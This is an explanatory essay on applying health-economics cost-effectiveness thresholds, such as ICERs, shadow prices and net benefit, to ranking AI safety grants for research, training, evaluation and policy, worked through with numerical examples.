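# Can a cost-effectiveness threshold rank AI safety interventions?

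## The spending decision and the terms it needs

Cost-effectiveness analysis compares ways of spending money by weighing what each one costs against how much of a desired effect it produces. Health economists use it to advise public health systems on which treatments to pay for. A treatment passes if each extra unit of health it produces costs no more than a threshold, the most the system will pay for one more unit. The threshold's usual symbol is λ (lambda), and its units are money per unit of effect. Funders of AI safety, the work of preventing serious harm from advanced AI systems, have looked for a similar figure because they too must turn proposals down and have no market prices for judging which ones are good value.

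A funder might have a fixed sum to divide among four kinds of work: technical research, training for new researchers, outside evaluation of AI models, and policy. Examples from 2026 show how much these differ.

The research grant is the largest, at $160 million. Coefficient Giving, a foundation called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, approved it for Resolution, a new organisation under Geoffrey Irving that works on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend for them). Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes this as its biggest AI safety grant ever. Spending on training comes in much smaller amounts. MATS, a nonprofit that runs research fellowships, held a ten-week programme from 28 September to 4 December 2026 that gave each fellow a stipend of $5,000 a month and $8,000 a month for computing, or roughly $30,000 in total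 before housing, meals and travel.

METR, a nonprofit that tests the most capable AI models, is an example of outside evaluation. In October, the AI company Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, so work like this needs donors. Policy is the most varied of the four. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, due 25 January 2026, invited projects in law, policy, international coordination and strategic analysis.

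Budgets vary as widely as the proposals do. EA Funds, which pools money from many donors, launched its Transformative AI Fund with about $1 million and expects to make grants typically below $150,000. Coefficient Giving is on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026 to technical AI safety, security and the growth of the field, up from $351 million in 2025. It still expects to "keep saying no to many proposals, even good ones".

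### Opportunity cost, QALYs and the ICER

The opportunity cost of a grant is the good the money would have done in its best alternative use, whether or not anyone estimates it. The $160 million that went to Resolution could instead have funded more than a thousand grants of $150,000, or it could have gone to global health. TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) reported that Coefficient Giving expects to give away about $2 billion in 2026, and that roughly half of that goes to charities that the evaluator GiveWell recommends.

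Health economists measure such losses in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. A QALY is a year of life weighted by the person's quality of health, with full health at 1 and death at 0, so four years at a weight of 0.75 count as three QALYs. Economists can use this unit to compare a treatment that lengthens life with one that relieves pain, and to estimate what a health system gives up when it buys something new. *Politicised Changes to the NICE Threshold Risk Making Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Performative* (Vallejo-Torres, Edney and colleagues, 2026) cites such an estimate for England. If new medicines cost the National Health Service an extra £1 billion a year, the resulting cuts to other care would lead to around 4,500 more deaths and the loss of nearly 120,000 QALYs each year. Nobody can identify the patients affected, who are spread across cancer screening, mental health services and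 waiting lists for surgery.

Costs and effects in this method are always incremental: they are differences from a comparator, meaning whatever would happen otherwise. Suppose the current drug for some disease costs £6,000 per patient and yields 3.5 QALYs, while a new one costs £10,000 and yields 4. The incremental cost is £4,000 and the incremental effect is 0.5 QALYs. Dividing the first by the second gives the incremental cost-effectiveness ratio, or ICER:

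ICER = (£10,000 − £6,000) / (4 − 3.5) = £8,000 per QALY

An analyst who divided the new drug's whole cost by its whole effect would get £2,500 per QALY, which is too low because the old drug already provided some of that health. Donors can make the same mistake by crediting a grant to METR with all of METR's work when another foundation would have paid its salaries anyway. In that case the grant buys only what METR can do with the additional money, which may be far less.

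### Expected harm averted and basis points

The effect of a successful safety grant is that some bad event becomes less likely, or does less damage if it comes. Expected harm averted puts both on one scale. It is the probability-weighted harm without the intervention, minus the probability-weighted harm with it:

expected harm averted = p₀H₀ − p₁H₁

Here p₀ and H₀ are the probability and size of the harm without the intervention, and p₁ and H₁ are the same quantities with it. For example, an imaginary catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening and would kill a million people. An intervention that cuts the chance to 1.9% averts 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 expected deaths. A second intervention leaves the chance at 2% but improves the emergency response, so that 950,000 people would die instead of a million. It also averts 0.02 × 50,000 = 1,000 expected deaths.

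Many estimates in this field concern only the probability and use basis points. A basis point of risk is one hundredth of a percentage point (0.01%, or one chance in ten thousand), so the fall from 2% to 1.9% is ten basis points. "Reducing the risk by 1%" is ambiguous, because it could mean a fall from 2% to 1.98% (two basis points) or from 2% to 1% (a hundred). A figure in basis points is also hard to interpret unless its author names the catastrophe and the period. In the example, each basis point corresponds to 100 expected deaths, but for a catastrophe that killed everyone it would correspond to some 800,000. Whether a funder should use deaths, basis points or another unit is a separate question.

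With the effect defined this way, the ICER formula doesn't change. The ICER is the extra cost divided by the extra expected harm averted.

### Three questions for one number

People tend to want a threshold for three different decisions: whether an intervention is worth funding at all, which of several independent interventions to fund first, and which version of a single programme to choose. Interventions are independent when a funder could pay for all of them and none would change the effects of the others. The table gives invented figures for four independent proposals, in order of cost per expected death averted.

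| Proposal | Cost | Expected deaths averted | Cost per expected death averted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy work | $2 million | 80 | $25,000 |
| Training programme | $3 million | 75 | $40,000 |
| Technical research | $4 million | 80 | $50,000 |
| Outside evaluation | $3 million | 30 | $100,000 |

A funder with $9 million can use the last column to decide what to fund first. The money covers policy, training and research before it runs out. The ranking uses no threshold. The budget determines where funding stops, which implies a price for the next unit of effect, and a threshold can be based on that price.

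Whether outside evaluation is worth funding depends on what the money could do outside the listed proposals, which the table doesn't show. If the funder could prevent a death through a health charity for $60,000, evaluation fails and the other three proposals pass. An error shared by all four estimates can change the decision on whether to spend without changing the ranking. If every estimate of effect is ten times too high, the proposals stay in the same order, but the cheapest costs $250,000 per expected death averted and all four fail.

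EA Funds has a seed grant of about $1 million, so it mostly has to rank options. Coefficient Giving, by contrast, says it will keep expanding as long as it finds opportunities worth backing. It also speeds up grants that are clearly above its "bar", so it needs some idea of where that bar is.

*Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, an essay commissioned by the grant evaluator SoGive, separates the same two jobs for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster. It argues that a donor choosing between global health and existential risk should compare the cost of saving a life in each, while a donor choosing among existential risk projects should look at how cheaply the best of them can reduce the risk by one basis point (0.01 percentage points). The author suspects that people often confuse the two and so overvalue their projects, and illustrates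 the error with headphones. Good headphones were worth at least $6,000 to the author in better mood and productivity, but excellent ones cost less than $500. Someone who knows only the first figure would pay $5,000 and think it a bargain. I find no flaw in the analogy, though it assumes the buyer can find out that the cheaper pair exists.

 A donor to AI safety often cannot.

A funder choosing between versions of one programme can buy only one, so it should compare the extra cost of the larger version with the extra deaths it averts, rather than compare each version's average cost per death averted. Suppose the training programme in the table also comes in a longer form that costs $6 million and averts 115 expected deaths, or about $52,000 each. Compared with the short form, it costs $3 million more and averts 40 more deaths, at $75,000 each. Whether the longer form is worth buying depends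 on what else that $3 million would fund. If the money would otherwise stay with technical research, it would avert 60 deaths there (assuming that part of a research grant does a proportionate part of the good), so the funder should keep the short programme. If there were no research proposal and the money would otherwise go to outside evaluation, it would avert only 30, so the funder should choose the long programme.

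Funders often face choices of this kind. For its winter 2027 cohort, MATS lists a $19,200 stipend and $24,000 of computing per fellow, about $13,000 more than in the autumn programme. Coefficient Giving encourages its strongest grantees to propose larger plans, and its staff recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress and is roughly tripling its capacity. Epoch's past record bears on whether to fund it at all, but the case for funding the expansion depends on what the added capacity will do.

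### Why the transfer from health is in doubt

Medical researchers can detect even a small effect by testing a treatment on enough patients. To detect a fall in the risk of death from 2% to 1.9%, a standard trial needs about 300,000 patients in each group, which is enormous but conceivable. Interventions against catastrophe can't be tested this way because, as *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* points out, nobody can create several worlds and try a different strategy in each. Suppose an intervention was meant to cut this year's risk of catastrophe from 2% to 1.9%, and the year passes safely. The chance of a safe year was 98.1% if the intervention worked and 98% if it did nothing, so the outcome is almost no evidence either way.

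The probability therefore has to come from judgement, and well-informed people judge differently. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this claim. By August Anthropic had raised its rating of a different risk, misalignment in high-stakes situations, from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). People can count those incidents, but they still have to judge how far the incidents should change an estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

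Giving evaluators more access helps only to a limited extent. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive non-public data, yet it reports that much of the evidence Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were significantly uncertain. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) records that the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. But agreeing that the risk is low doesn't provide the numbers an ICER needs, which are the risk with a given grant and the risk without it.

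Grantees can count results that come earlier in the causal chain than averted harm. MATS reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security, and that the programme has produced more than 215 research publications in four years. To turn these figures into expected harm averted, someone has to estimate how many of those people would have entered the field anyway, what their research changes, and how much that change lowers the risk. For policy work, the chain runs through legislators and regulators instead. There is little reason to expect the errors in two such estimates to have the same size or even the same direction, so a funder cannot assume they will cancel out when ranking one proposal against the other.

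## How a fixed budget produces a shadow price

Even with perfect estimates of costs and effects, a funder would still have to choose which grants to make. Weinstein and Zeckhauser (1973), in *Critical Ratios and Efficient Allocation*, worked out how to do this for a government agency with a fixed budget and a list of independent projects. The agency wants the largest total benefit and can fund any combination of projects within its budget. It can also fund part of a project and get a proportionate part of the benefit.

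The solution is to divide each project's benefit by the resources it uses, sort the projects by that ratio, and fund them from the top until the money runs out. Their example has five projects and a budget of 70.

| Project | Benefit | Resources used | Benefit per unit of resource | Share funded | Benefit obtained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 40 | 10 | 4.0 | all | 40 |
| 3 | 100 | 40 | 2.5 | all | 100 |
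| 2 | 60 | 30 | 2.0 | two thirds | 40 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 1.0 | none | 0 |
| 5 | 30 | 40 | 0.75 | none | 0 |

Projects 4 and 3 together cost 50. The remaining 20 of the budget pays for two thirds of project 2, which brings the total benefit to 180. Weinstein and Zeckhauser call the ratio at which the money runs out, which is 2.0 here, the critical ratio. Projects above it get full funding, and projects below it get nothing.

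No other allocation does better, because moving any unit of money loses benefit. Taking a unit from project 2 loses 2 units of benefit, and taking it from project 3 or 4 loses more. Spending that unit on project 1 would gain only 1, and spending it on project 5 only 0.75. Moving money from project 3 or 4 to the unfunded part of project 2 also loses benefit, because project 2 has a lower ratio of benefit to cost. Funding projects in order of total benefit does worse. The agency would spend its whole budget on projects 3 and 2 and get 160 units of benefit, leaving nothing for project 4, which is small but produces four units of benefit for each unit of money.

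### The critical ratio as a price

Write bᵢ for the benefit of project i, cᵢ for its cost, xᵢ for the fraction of it that the agency funds, and B for the budget. The agency's problem is to

maximise Σ xᵢbᵢ, subject to Σ xᵢcᵢ ≤ B and 0 ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1

Mathematicians often solve problems of this kind with a Lagrange multiplier, which replaces a limit on something scarce with a charge for using it. Suppose the agency could spend as much as it liked but had to subtract μ (mu) units of benefit for every unit of money it spent. It would then maximise

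Σ xᵢ(bᵢ − μcᵢ)

and would fund every project whose benefit exceeded the charge on its cost. If the charge is too low, the agency spends more than 70, and if it is too high, some of the 70 stays in the bank. The right charge in this example is 2. Project 4 is then worth 40 − 2 × 10 = 20 after the charge, and project 3 is worth 100 − 2 × 40, which is also 20. Project 2 comes to exactly zero, so the agency doesn't mind what fraction of it to fund. Projects 1 and 5 come to −20 and −50. The agency makes the same choices as before, although the budget limit has gone from the problem.

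The charge also gives a short proof that 180 is the maximum. The benefit of any set of projects equals the charge on the money they use plus the remainder. With 70 to spend, the charge cannot exceed 2 × 70 = 140. The remainder cannot exceed 40, the sum for projects 3 and 4, because no other project has a positive remainder. No affordable set can produce more than 140 + 40 = 180.

The charge μ equals the critical ratio. It is also the shadow price of the budget, which is the extra benefit that one more unit of money would buy. With a budget of 71 instead of 70, the agency would put the extra unit into project 2 and gain 2 units of benefit. The threshold λ is the inverse of μ, or 0.5 units of money per unit of benefit. If the money were in millions of dollars and the benefits were expected deaths averted, the shadow price would be two deaths averted per $1 million and λ would be $500,000 per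 death averted.

Readers of the literature should check the units, because both names and units vary. Weinstein and Zeckhauser use λ for benefit per unit of money, whereas Thokala, Ochalek and colleagues (2018), in *Cost-effectiveness thresholds*, use "critical ratio" for money per unit of benefit.

Weinstein and Zeckhauser mainly wanted to show that the same mathematics governs problems that look unrelated, including the design of statistical tests. A statistician limits the chance of a false alarm, often to 5%, and wants the best chance of detecting a real effect. Counting a possible result of the experiment as a detection uses up some of that limit and adds some chance of detecting a real effect. The statistician should rank the results by how much chance of detection they add per unit of false-alarm risk, then count them as detections from the top until the limit runs out. Jerzy Neyman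 and Egon Pearson had proved this decades earlier.

The budget rule reached medicine through Weinstein's work with William Stason on treating high blood pressure, which also brought QALYs to prominence. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Medical Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* (Meltzer, 2001), Weinstein and Stason cited Weinstein's earlier work with Zeckhauser as the link between cost-effectiveness and maximising welfare.

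### How the threshold moves with the budget

The shadow price λ is 2 only while project 2 is the one that gains or loses funding when the budget changes. Repeating the calculation for every possible budget, with the same five projects, gives a different λ for each range of budgets in which a different project is the one affected.

| Budget | Project that gets the next unit of money | Shadow price (benefit per unit of money) | λ (money per unit of benefit) |
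| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 10 | 4 | 4.0 | 0.25 |
| 10 to 50 | 3 | 2.5 | 0.40 |
| 50 to 80 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.50 |
| 80 to 100 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 100 to 140 | 5 | 0.75 | 1.33 |
| over 140 | none | 0 | no limit |

Culyer (2015), in *Cost-effectiveness thresholds in health care*, pictures this as a shelf of books arranged from tallest to shortest. Each book is a treatment, its height is the health it produces per dollar, and its width is its cost. A health system buys from the tall end until it has spent its budget, so a richer system also buys some of the shorter books.

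In *Mathematical programming for the optimal allocation of health care resources*, Epstein, Chalabi and colleagues (2005) found the same staircase in more realistic data. They used three groups of treatments recently appraised by NICE, which advises the health service in England on what to fund. The shadow price stayed flat while extra money expanded one treatment, then dropped when the money moved on to the next. At a budget of £338 million, every group of patients had its most effective treatment, so further money bought no more health.

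The order of the projects is the same throughout this table. An agency with 30 to spend and an agency with 120 should both start with project 4 and then move to project 3. When projects are independent, their ratios determine the funding order, and the threshold determines only where to stop.

Epstein and colleagues point out that a decision maker can set the budget and let it determine the threshold, or set the threshold and let it determine total spending. Setting the two separately can lead to overspending or underspending. If the agency with a budget of 70 set a threshold of 1.00, it would approve projects 1 to 4, which cost 100. If it set a threshold of 0.30, it would approve only project 4 and leave 60 unspent. For a fixed budget, the right threshold depends on the available projects, not on opinions about what a unit of benefit ought to be worth.

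Sometimes the budget runs out just as a project is fully funded, and then λ is a range. The funder with $9 million in the earlier example could pay for policy work, training and technical research with nothing left over. With slightly less money it would cut back technical research, which costs $50,000 per expected death averted, and with slightly more it would start funding outside evaluation, which costs $100,000. Any threshold between those two figures selects the same three proposals. With $10 million the funder could also pay for a third of the evaluation proposal, and λ would be $100,000.

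### What the rule assumes

The theorem depends on five assumptions.

- Projects are divisible. Thokala and colleagues give the example of specialist equipment, which a hospital must buy whole. A fellowship programme comes closer, since a funder can pay for more or fewer fellows. Half of an evaluation team, on the other hand, may not produce half of a risk assessment.
- Returns are constant, so that the last dollar spent on a project does as much good as the first. If returns diminish, the funder should shift money between projects until the next dollar buys the same benefit in each of them. Garber (1999), in *Advances in Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of Health Interventions*, describes the rule for health care in this form.
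- Projects are independent. Better early diagnosis can make a treatment more effective, and then neither has a single ratio of its own. Alternative versions of one programme also break the assumption.
- Money is the only constraint. Epstein and colleagues note that ratios alone cannot handle a second limit, such as a cap on each year's spending or a shortage of specialist staff.
- All benefits are in one unit. Culyer complains that a very large number of studies of health programmes in poorer countries measure outcomes that nobody can compare.

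Paulden (2016), in *Opportunity cost and social values in health care resource allocation*, adds that the usual model has a single decision maker with a single objective. Two foundations that share a goal but choose grants separately don't meet that condition, nor does a single foundation whose board also wants to spread its money across fields.

Without the divisibility assumption, the agency must fund projects whole, and the best total in the five-project example falls from 180 to 160. The agency can reach 160 with projects 1, 3 and 4 or with projects 2 and 3, and each combination costs exactly 70. Neither follows the critical ratio. The first includes project 1, whose ratio of 1.0 is half the critical ratio, but leaves out project 2. The second leaves out project 4, which has the best ratio on the list. No other cut-off would produce either combination, because a cut-off low enough to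 admit project 1 also admits project 2, and one low enough to admit project 2 also admits project 4.

According to *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources*, any solution that the method finds is a true one, but it doesn't find a solution to every problem. It fails here because no charge selects a set of projects that costs 70. A charge between 2 and 2.5 selects projects 3 and 4, which cost 50. Lowering the charge to between 1 and 2 adds project 2 and raises the cost to 80. Projects 3 and 4 are still the best possible use of 50. *Resource-efficient formulations of the Knapsack problem for quantum computing* (2026) proves the general case, that whole projects taken in order of their ratios, stopping before the first that doesn't fit, give the most benefit for the sum they actually cost. The agency still has to decide what to do with the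 remaining 20.

Thokala and colleagues work through a similar case with seven treatments and £50 million. If the health service can fund treatments in part, it buys all of treatments A (£32 million for 7,000 QALYs) and D (£10 million for 2,000). It spends the last £8 million on 36% of treatment B, which would cost £22 million in full and yield 4,000 QALYs. The total is about 10,455 QALYs, and λ is B's ratio of £5,500 per QALY. If the service must buy treatments whole, it can gain at most 10,000 QALYs. It still buys A and D, but then adds the two treatments with the worst ratios, £6,667 and £7,500 per QALY, because they are the only ones it can still afford.

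### When a threshold can replace the full list

A funder that follows Weinstein and Zeckhauser's rule directly needs to know the cost and effect of everything it might fund. The economists Stephen Birch and Amiram Gafni, long-standing critics of thresholds, propose that health systems solve the whole allocation problem by mathematical programming, which can handle projects that can't be partly funded and returns that change with scale. Paulden accepts many of their criticisms but doubts that health systems could gather the information this requires. To use a threshold, a funder only needs to know the cost per unit of benefit in the project that would lose money to a new one.

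Thokala and colleagues illustrate this by adding an eighth treatment, X, to their example. X costs £5.2 million and yields 1,000 QALYs, or £5,200 per QALY. This is below the £5,500 threshold, so X should be funded. Going through the full list leads to the same decision. The £5.2 million comes out of treatment B, where it was producing about 945 QALYs, so patients as a whole gain about 55.

The shortcut works because X costs less than the £8 million the service was spending on B. Suppose X cost £18 million and yielded 3,350 QALYs, or about £5,370 each. It would still pass the £5,500 threshold, but to pay for it the service would have to give up all its spending on B and D, which were producing 1,455 and 2,000 QALYs respectively. The service would lose about 3,455 QALYs to gain 3,350. The threshold gives the wrong answer because λ reflects only B, and D was better value than B.

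Paulden and McCabe (2017), in *The Impact of Non-Divisibility, Diminishing Marginal Returns to Scale*, simulated a small imaginary health system to find out when a single threshold is exactly right. Treatments must be divisible with constant returns, one of them must be only partly funded at the start, and each new treatment must be small enough that the system can accommodate it by adjusting only the partly funded one. Otherwise the correct threshold depends on the new treatment's size and whether it costs or saves money. Accounting for these complications makes it harder for new treatments to qualify, so a funder that ignores them will tend to approve too many.

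Small projects also limit the loss when a funder cannot split them. *Integrality Gaps of Linear and Semi-definite Programming Relaxations for Knapsack* (2010) includes the well-known result that a funder who goes down the list and stops at the first project that doesn't fit loses at most the benefit of the single most valuable project. The shadow price gives a second limit. Compared with a funder who can split projects, this one loses only what its unspent money would have bought at the shadow price. In the five-project example, that is 20 × 2 = 40, the difference between 180 and the 140 from projects 3 and 4. Because every funded project returned at least the shadow price per unit of money, the share of benefit lost cannot exceed the share of the budget left unspent. Here those shares are 22% and 29%. If no project costs more than 1% of the budget, the loss is below 1%.

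Epstein and colleagues found a large difference of this kind between two groups of patients. For fairness, they required the health service to treat everyone in a group alike rather than split the group. Applying this rule to the large group with type 1 diabetes led to a loss of 520 QALYs, compared with 19 for the small group of people under 60 with non-Hodgkin lymphoma.

AI safety grants are often large relative to the budgets they come from. At the Transformative AI Fund, a $150,000 grant would take about 15% of the initial $1 million. Resolution's $160 million grant equals as much as 16% of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to the field in 2026. A small fund with all its proposals in hand doesn't need a threshold, because it can compare the possible combinations directly. A spreadsheet can handle the 1,024 combinations that ten proposals make. A threshold is more useful to a large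 funder that answers proposals as they arrive, if most of them are small. For a grant the size of Resolution's, even that funder should list the grants it would have to give up and add together what they would have achieved.

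## Net benefit as a score

A funder with a threshold can combine an option's cost and effect into one score. The starting point is the rule that an option passes if its ICER is below λ:

ΔC / ΔE < λ

Here ΔC is the extra cost over the comparator and ΔE is the extra effect. If ΔE is positive, multiplying both sides by it and moving the cost across gives

INB = λΔE − ΔC > 0

INB stands for incremental net benefit. It is the extra effect, valued at λ per unit, minus the extra cost. Dividing it by λ gives the same score in units of effect:

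ΔE − ΔC/λ

If λ reflects opportunity cost, ΔC/λ is the effect the money would have produced elsewhere. *Net Health Benefits* (Stinnett and Mullahy, 1998) proposed the net-benefit approach when health economists were trying to put confidence intervals around ICERs, and argued that such intervals are inappropriate in many situations.

The new drug in the first section's example cost £4,000 more than the old one and produced 0.5 more QALYs. At a threshold of £20,000 per QALY, its INB is 20,000 × 0.5 − 4,000 = £6,000 per patient. Measured in QALYs, the patient gains 0.5, but the £4,000 would have bought 0.2 elsewhere, so the net gain is 0.3 QALYs.

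The agency with five projects already used this second form of the score. Its charge on spending was 1/λ, and the 20 units left for project 4 were that project's net benefit.

In a chapter of Briggs's collection *Statistical Methods for Cost-Effectiveness Research* (2003), Andrew Willan points out that a graph of INB against λ is a straight line. Its slope is the extra effect, it meets the vertical axis at minus the extra cost, and it crosses the horizontal axis where λ equals the ICER. The formula can also combine several kinds of effect. A funder whose programme lowers the risk of two different catastrophes can multiply each reduction in risk by its own λ, add the results and subtract the extra cost once.

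### Zero and negative effects

The step from the ICER to INB required a positive ΔE. If ΔE is negative, the inequality reverses, and if ΔE is zero, the ICER is undefined. The table shows five hypothetical changes to an existing safety programme, with effects in basis points of risk averted and λ set at $8 million per basis point.

| Change | Extra cost | Extra basis points averted | ICER per basis point | INB |
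| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expand it | $10 million | 2 | $5 million | $6 million |
| Cut it back | −$10 million | −2 | $5 million | −$6 million |
| Replace it with something cheaper and better | −$10 million | 2 | −$5 million | $26 million |
| Replace it with something dearer and worse | $10 million | −2 | −$5 million | −$26 million |
| Deliver the same effect for less | −$10 million | 0 | undefined | $10 million |

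Expanding the programme and cutting it back have the same ICER, $5 million per basis point. For a funder willing to pay $8 million per basis point, expansion is a good buy, but cutting back is a bad deal because it saves only $5 million for each basis point the funder gives up. The two replacements also share an ICER, although one saves money and lowers the risk while the other costs money and raises it.

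ICERs are also misleading when effects are close to zero. A $10 million project that averts 0.01 basis points of risk has an ICER of $1 billion per basis point, and one that adds 0.01 basis points has an ICER of minus $1 billion. Their INBs are −$9.92 million and −$10.08 million, so the two projects are almost equally bad. Safety funders may often face this problem because they can be unsure whether a small effect is positive or negative.

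Negative ICERs don't correctly rank options that add years and save money. Willan compares three treatments with a standard one. Treatment 1 adds two years and saves $2,000, treatment 2 adds four years and saves $4,000, and treatment 3 adds four years and saves $2,000. Treatments 1 and 2 both have an ICER of −$1,000 per year, though treatment 2 adds twice as many years and saves twice as much. Treatment 3 adds more years than treatment 1 for the same saving but has a higher ICER, −$500 per year, which would normally count against it. At any positive threshold, INB ranks treatment 2 first, treatment 3 second and treatment 1 last.

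Some real treatments save money. In *The cost-effectiveness of vitamin D supplementation*, Briody, Pittas and colleagues (2026) simulated giving vitamin D to American adults with prediabetes. Over a lifetime, the supplements would save $3,208 and add 0.12 QALYs per person, for a net benefit of $15,483 at $100,000 per QALY. They ranked their results across patient groups by net benefit because some ICERs could be negative.

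O'Mahony (2020), in *Does Cost‑Effectiveness Analysis Really Need to Abandon the Incremental Cost‑Effectiveness Ratio*, considers part of this criticism overstated. Analysts already have a convention against reporting negative ICERs, so readers should have none to misinterpret. O'Mahony sees the real advantage of net benefit as its ability to measure how much better or worse an option is when a ratio can't.

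### Dominance and extended dominance

One option dominates another if it is at least as good on both cost and effect and better on at least one of them. A funder can discard the dominated option without choosing a threshold. In extended dominance, no single option dominates the inferior one, but a mixture of two others does.

Eckermann, Briggs and Willan illustrate both in *Health Technology Assessment in the Cost-Disutility Plane*, using six strategies for treating acid reflux disease over 12 months. The table shows each strategy's cost relative to the cheapest strategy and its weeks of symptoms relative to the most effective one.

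| Strategy | Extra cost per patient | Extra weeks of symptoms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C | $0 | 5.69 |
| A | $28 | 3.04 |
| E | $87 | 1.32 |
| D | $147 | 7.81 |
| F | $297 | 0.72 |
| B | $438 | 0 |

C, A and E all dominate D, because each costs less and leaves patients with fewer weeks of symptoms. No single strategy dominates F, but giving E to 54% of patients and B to the other 46% would. That mix would cost about $248 per patient and leave an average of 0.71 extra weeks of symptoms, both lower than F's figures.

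F is not the best choice at any threshold. Moving from E to F costs $350 for each week of symptoms avoided, so E is better than F at any threshold below $350. Moving from F to B costs only $196 per week, so B is better than F at any threshold above $196. With D and F ruled out, C is best up to a threshold of about $10 per week, A from there to $35, E from $35 to $266, and B above that.

This reasoning assumes that any money the system saves is worth something elsewhere. If the system had $300 per patient that it could not spend on anything else, and had to treat everyone alike, F would be the best strategy it could afford. A safety funder with money earmarked for a single programme could be in the same position.

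### Minimising cost plus remaining harm

Because safety work aims to prevent harm, it can be more natural to count the harm that remains. Let H be the probability-weighted harm if the funder does nothing, and Rᵢ the harm that remains under option i. The option's effect is Eᵢ = H − Rᵢ, so its net benefit is

λEᵢ − Cᵢ = λH − (λRᵢ + Cᵢ)

Because λH is the same for every option, the option with the highest net benefit is the one with the lowest λRᵢ + Cᵢ, which is its remaining harm valued at λ plus its cost. Eckermann and colleagues prove this using the most effective option as their zero point for harm. Moving the zero point changes every total by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same.

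At $100 per week of symptoms, the totals for the reflux strategies are $219 for E, $332 for A, $369 for F, $438 for B, $569 for C and $928 for D. E is best, as expected. F comes third, ahead of B and C, even though B and C are each best at some threshold and F never is. O'Mahony notes that a dominated option may still interest decision makers for other reasons, such as patients' preferences. By these totals, choosing F over E for such reasons would lose $150 of net benefit per patient, and choosing D over E would lose $709.

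A funder doesn't need to know H to use this method. Two funders who put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 2% and 20% will choose the same option if they agree on how many basis points of risk each option averts. But they may well disagree about that too. If both expect a programme to remove a hundredth of the risk, the first will credit it with two basis points and the second with twenty.

### Two versions of one programme

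Suppose a funder can pay for one of two versions of an evaluation programme. Version A costs $10 million and averts 2 basis points of risk, or $5 million per basis point. Version B costs $40 million and averts 5, or $8 million per basis point. A always has the better ratio, but which version has the higher INB depends on the threshold.

| λ per basis point | INB of A | INB of B | Best choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
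| $4 million | −$2 million | −$20 million | neither |
| $8 million | $6 million | $0 | A |
| $10 million | $10 million | $10 million | tie |
| $20 million | $30 million | $60 million | B |

The order changes at $10 million because B costs $30 million more than A and averts 3 more basis points, which is $10 million for each extra basis point. As with the longer training programme in the first section, the choice depends on what the extra money would do elsewhere. At a threshold of $8 million, $30 million spent elsewhere would avert 3.75 basis points, so A ranks higher. At $20 million, it would avert only 1.5, so B ranks higher. The threshold changes the ranking here, unlike in the earlier list of independent proposals.

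The harm-minimising form gives the same result. If the initial risk is 200 basis points, A leaves 198 and B leaves 195. At λ = $8 million, the total is $1,594 million for A and $1,600 million for B, so A is better by $6 million. At λ = $20 million, the total is $3,970 million for A and $3,940 million for B, so B is better by $30 million.

At $9 million per basis point, B passes the threshold with an INB of $5 million, but A is the better choice because its INB is $8 million. An analyst who compared B only with doing nothing would miss this. Such mistakes are common in medicine. O'Mahony cites a review of cost-effectiveness studies of colorectal cancer screening in which nearly a third failed to present properly incremental results. With net benefit, the analyst can score every option against the same baseline and pick the one with the highest score. *Compression systems for venous leg ulcers*,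 which compares many rival treatments, reports net monetary benefit partly to avoid the step-by-step comparisons that ICERs require.

The options should include funding nothing. *Some reflections on the use of inappropriate comparators in CEA* (Sacristán, Abellán-Perpiñán and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a new treatment that costs $90,000 and yields 0.8 QALYs, where the existing one costs $88,000 and yields 0.7. The new treatment's ICER is $20,000 per QALY, well below the paper's threshold of $50,000, and its INB over the existing one is $3,000. But if going without treatment costs nothing and yields no QALYs, its INB over no treatment is −$50,000. The existing treatment was such poor value that a slight improvement on it looked cost-effective. Sacristán and colleagues suggest also comparing every treatment with one common reference to catch this. A safety funder can make the same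 check before it pays to upgrade a programme it inherited.

The value of leftover money also matters. Pannell Discussions' *323. NPV versus BCR part 2*, a post on project appraisal, compares five versions of a project with benefits in dollars. The version with the highest benefit-cost ratio costs $10 and returns $200, for a net value of $190. The version with the highest net value costs $310 and returns $800, for a net value of $490. The post recommends this version to anyone with $600 to spend, but acknowledges that the recommendation holds only if the money has no other use. If other projects would return $3 for each dollar, the funder should subtract $3 from the benefits for every dollar of cost, and the best version becomes one that costs $60 and returns $400.

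### Why total INB misorders independent programmes

Now suppose B is a separate programme, and the funder can also choose from four independent programmes like A, each of which costs $10 million and averts 2 basis points. The budget is $40 million and the threshold is $20 million per basis point. B has an INB of $60 million, and each small programme has an INB of $30 million. A funder that ranks by INB funds B first, which uses the whole budget and averts 5 basis points. A funder that ranks by cost per basis point funds the four small programmes and averts 8 basis points.

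Total INB grows with the size of a programme, so sorting by it favours large programmes and ignores how much of the budget each one uses. Pannell Discussions' *322. NPV versus BCR part 1* warns that under a fixed budget, ranking unrelated projects by net value instead of by benefit-cost ratio can give much worse results. Dividing each programme's INB by its cost also solves the problem. The result is λ times the effect per dollar, minus 1, so it ranks programmes in the same order as the benefit-cost ratio.

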